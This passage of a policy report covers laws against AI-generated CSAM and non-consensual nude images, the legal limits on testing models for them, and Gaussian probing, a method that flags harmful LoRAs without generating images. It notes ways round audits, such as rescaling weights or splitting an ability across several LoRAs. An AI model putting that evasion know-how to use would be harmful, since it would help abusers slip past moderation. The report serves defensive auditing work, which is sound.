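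Bouchaud and Semenzin welcome the prohibition but note that its wording may be too narrow to cover every kind of harm. For example, recital 12 excludes partly nude images that reveal no intimate parts, so the prohibition would not cover software that edits a photo to show a colleague in underwear. Minnesota's longer list of body parts would cover many such images.

Kamachee and colleagues, who wrote before the final text, argue that a model needs nearly the same abilities to make a consensual nude as a non-consensual one, so safeguards in the weights tend to prevent both. The exception for consent is useful to a hosted service that can ask for consent, but much less useful to a developer of open weights, who can't.

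### Testing for images that are illegal to make

To show that its safeguards are adequate, a developer has to measure how often they fail. If none of *n* independent attempts produces the prohibited image, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 3/*n*. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take 3,000 attempts without a failure. For CSAM, however, each attempt may be a crime. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) states that trying to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States, whatever the reason.

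#### Substitutes and legal permission

One lawful approach is to test whether a model can generate a substitute combination, such as the child wearing glasses used by Creţu and colleagues. A developer can also check separately whether the model generates children and whether it generates adult nudity. A regulator cannot determine from either test exactly how often the model would generate the illegal combination.

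Testing for NCII is easier because the person in the test can be imaginary, as in AI Forensics' experiment. Bouchaud and Faddoul point out that a detector must check both for nudity and that the person in the edited image is still recognisably the one in the original, because a nude of someone else isn't NCII.

Governments can also permit testing. Recital 13 of the EU regulation says that the CSAM prohibition shouldn't prevent legitimate tests of whether a system complies with it, but this applies only where national law recognises a defence. A developer with offices in several EU countries may therefore be allowed to test in one but not in another. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to run such tests. In its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026), the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity, offers to help with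 independent audits before and after a model's release.

Testing a model with legal permission is the most direct way to find out whether it can produce abusive images, but somebody still has to look at the images the tests produce and store them securely. Such testing is also impractical for a site that receives hundreds of LoRAs a day.

#### Auditing a model without generating images

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed Gaussian probing, a method that examines how a LoRA changes the activity inside a model when the model processes random noise. The method produces no images.

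The program adds the LoRA to its base model, gives the model a latent of random noise and no prompt, and runs a series of denoising steps. At each step, it records the activity of a chosen layer in the network. It never uses the autoencoder to turn a latent into a picture. After repeating this with many different samples of noise, it averages the results:

$$\Phi(\Delta) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H^{(t)}(\Delta;\nu_j)$$

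Here *Δ* is the LoRA, *ν<sub>j</sub>* is one of *m* samples of noise, *T* is the number of steps, and *H<sup>(t)</sup>* is the recorded activity at step *t*. The result, *Φ*, is a list of numbers that serves as a fingerprint of the LoRA's effect. A classifier then learns to tell harmful LoRAs from harmless ones by their fingerprints, using examples whose training data is known.

The researchers first tested Gaussian probing on legal material. They trained 1,000 LoRAs on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings so that the classifier couldn't rely on them, and used 1,024 noise samples for each LoRA. They then tested the classifier on LoRAs trained on image collections that were new to it. A simpler method that examined the LoRA's weights directly sometimes scored higher, but the researchers found that it was partly recognising the collections rather than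 their content. That would be a serious weakness, because offenders use collections that no auditor has seen. Gaussian probing also works if someone rescales the weights to disguise the file.

For the final test, the team used LoRAs from public sites and LoRAs that offenders had made for CSAM, to which authorised organisations gave it lawful access. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a press release from July 2026, reports that the method identified the CSAM models with 100% accuracy. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, so a perfect score on 300 LoRAs, for example, would still be compatible with a true miss rate of 1%.

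False alarms would also be hard to resolve. If a site received 1,200 LoRAs a day and the method wrongly flagged 1% of them, moderators would have 12 harmless files to review each day. In the United States, they couldn't check a flagged file by running the model, so they would have to rely on the description and the uploader's history, or delete the file.

Suriyakumar and colleagues limit their claim to LoRAs trained directly on the harmful material. The method doesn't cover a harmful ability that appears only when a user combines several files. This matters most for NCII, because one LoRA may contain a woman's likeness and another may improve how the model renders nudity in general, and each could pass an audit alone. The method is also of little use for judging whether a base model complies with the EU prohibition, because it measures what a LoRA adds.

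*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), which had support from the UK AI Security Institute, looks for harmful LoRAs without relying on their output. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated CSAM, notes that hardly anyone has studied how to assess video generators for it. For models of real people, *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (2026) suggests checking whether a model was trained on pictures of a particular person, rather than on one particular picture. A site that could do this reliably could enforce a rule like Civitai's even when the uploader leaves the person's name out of the listing.
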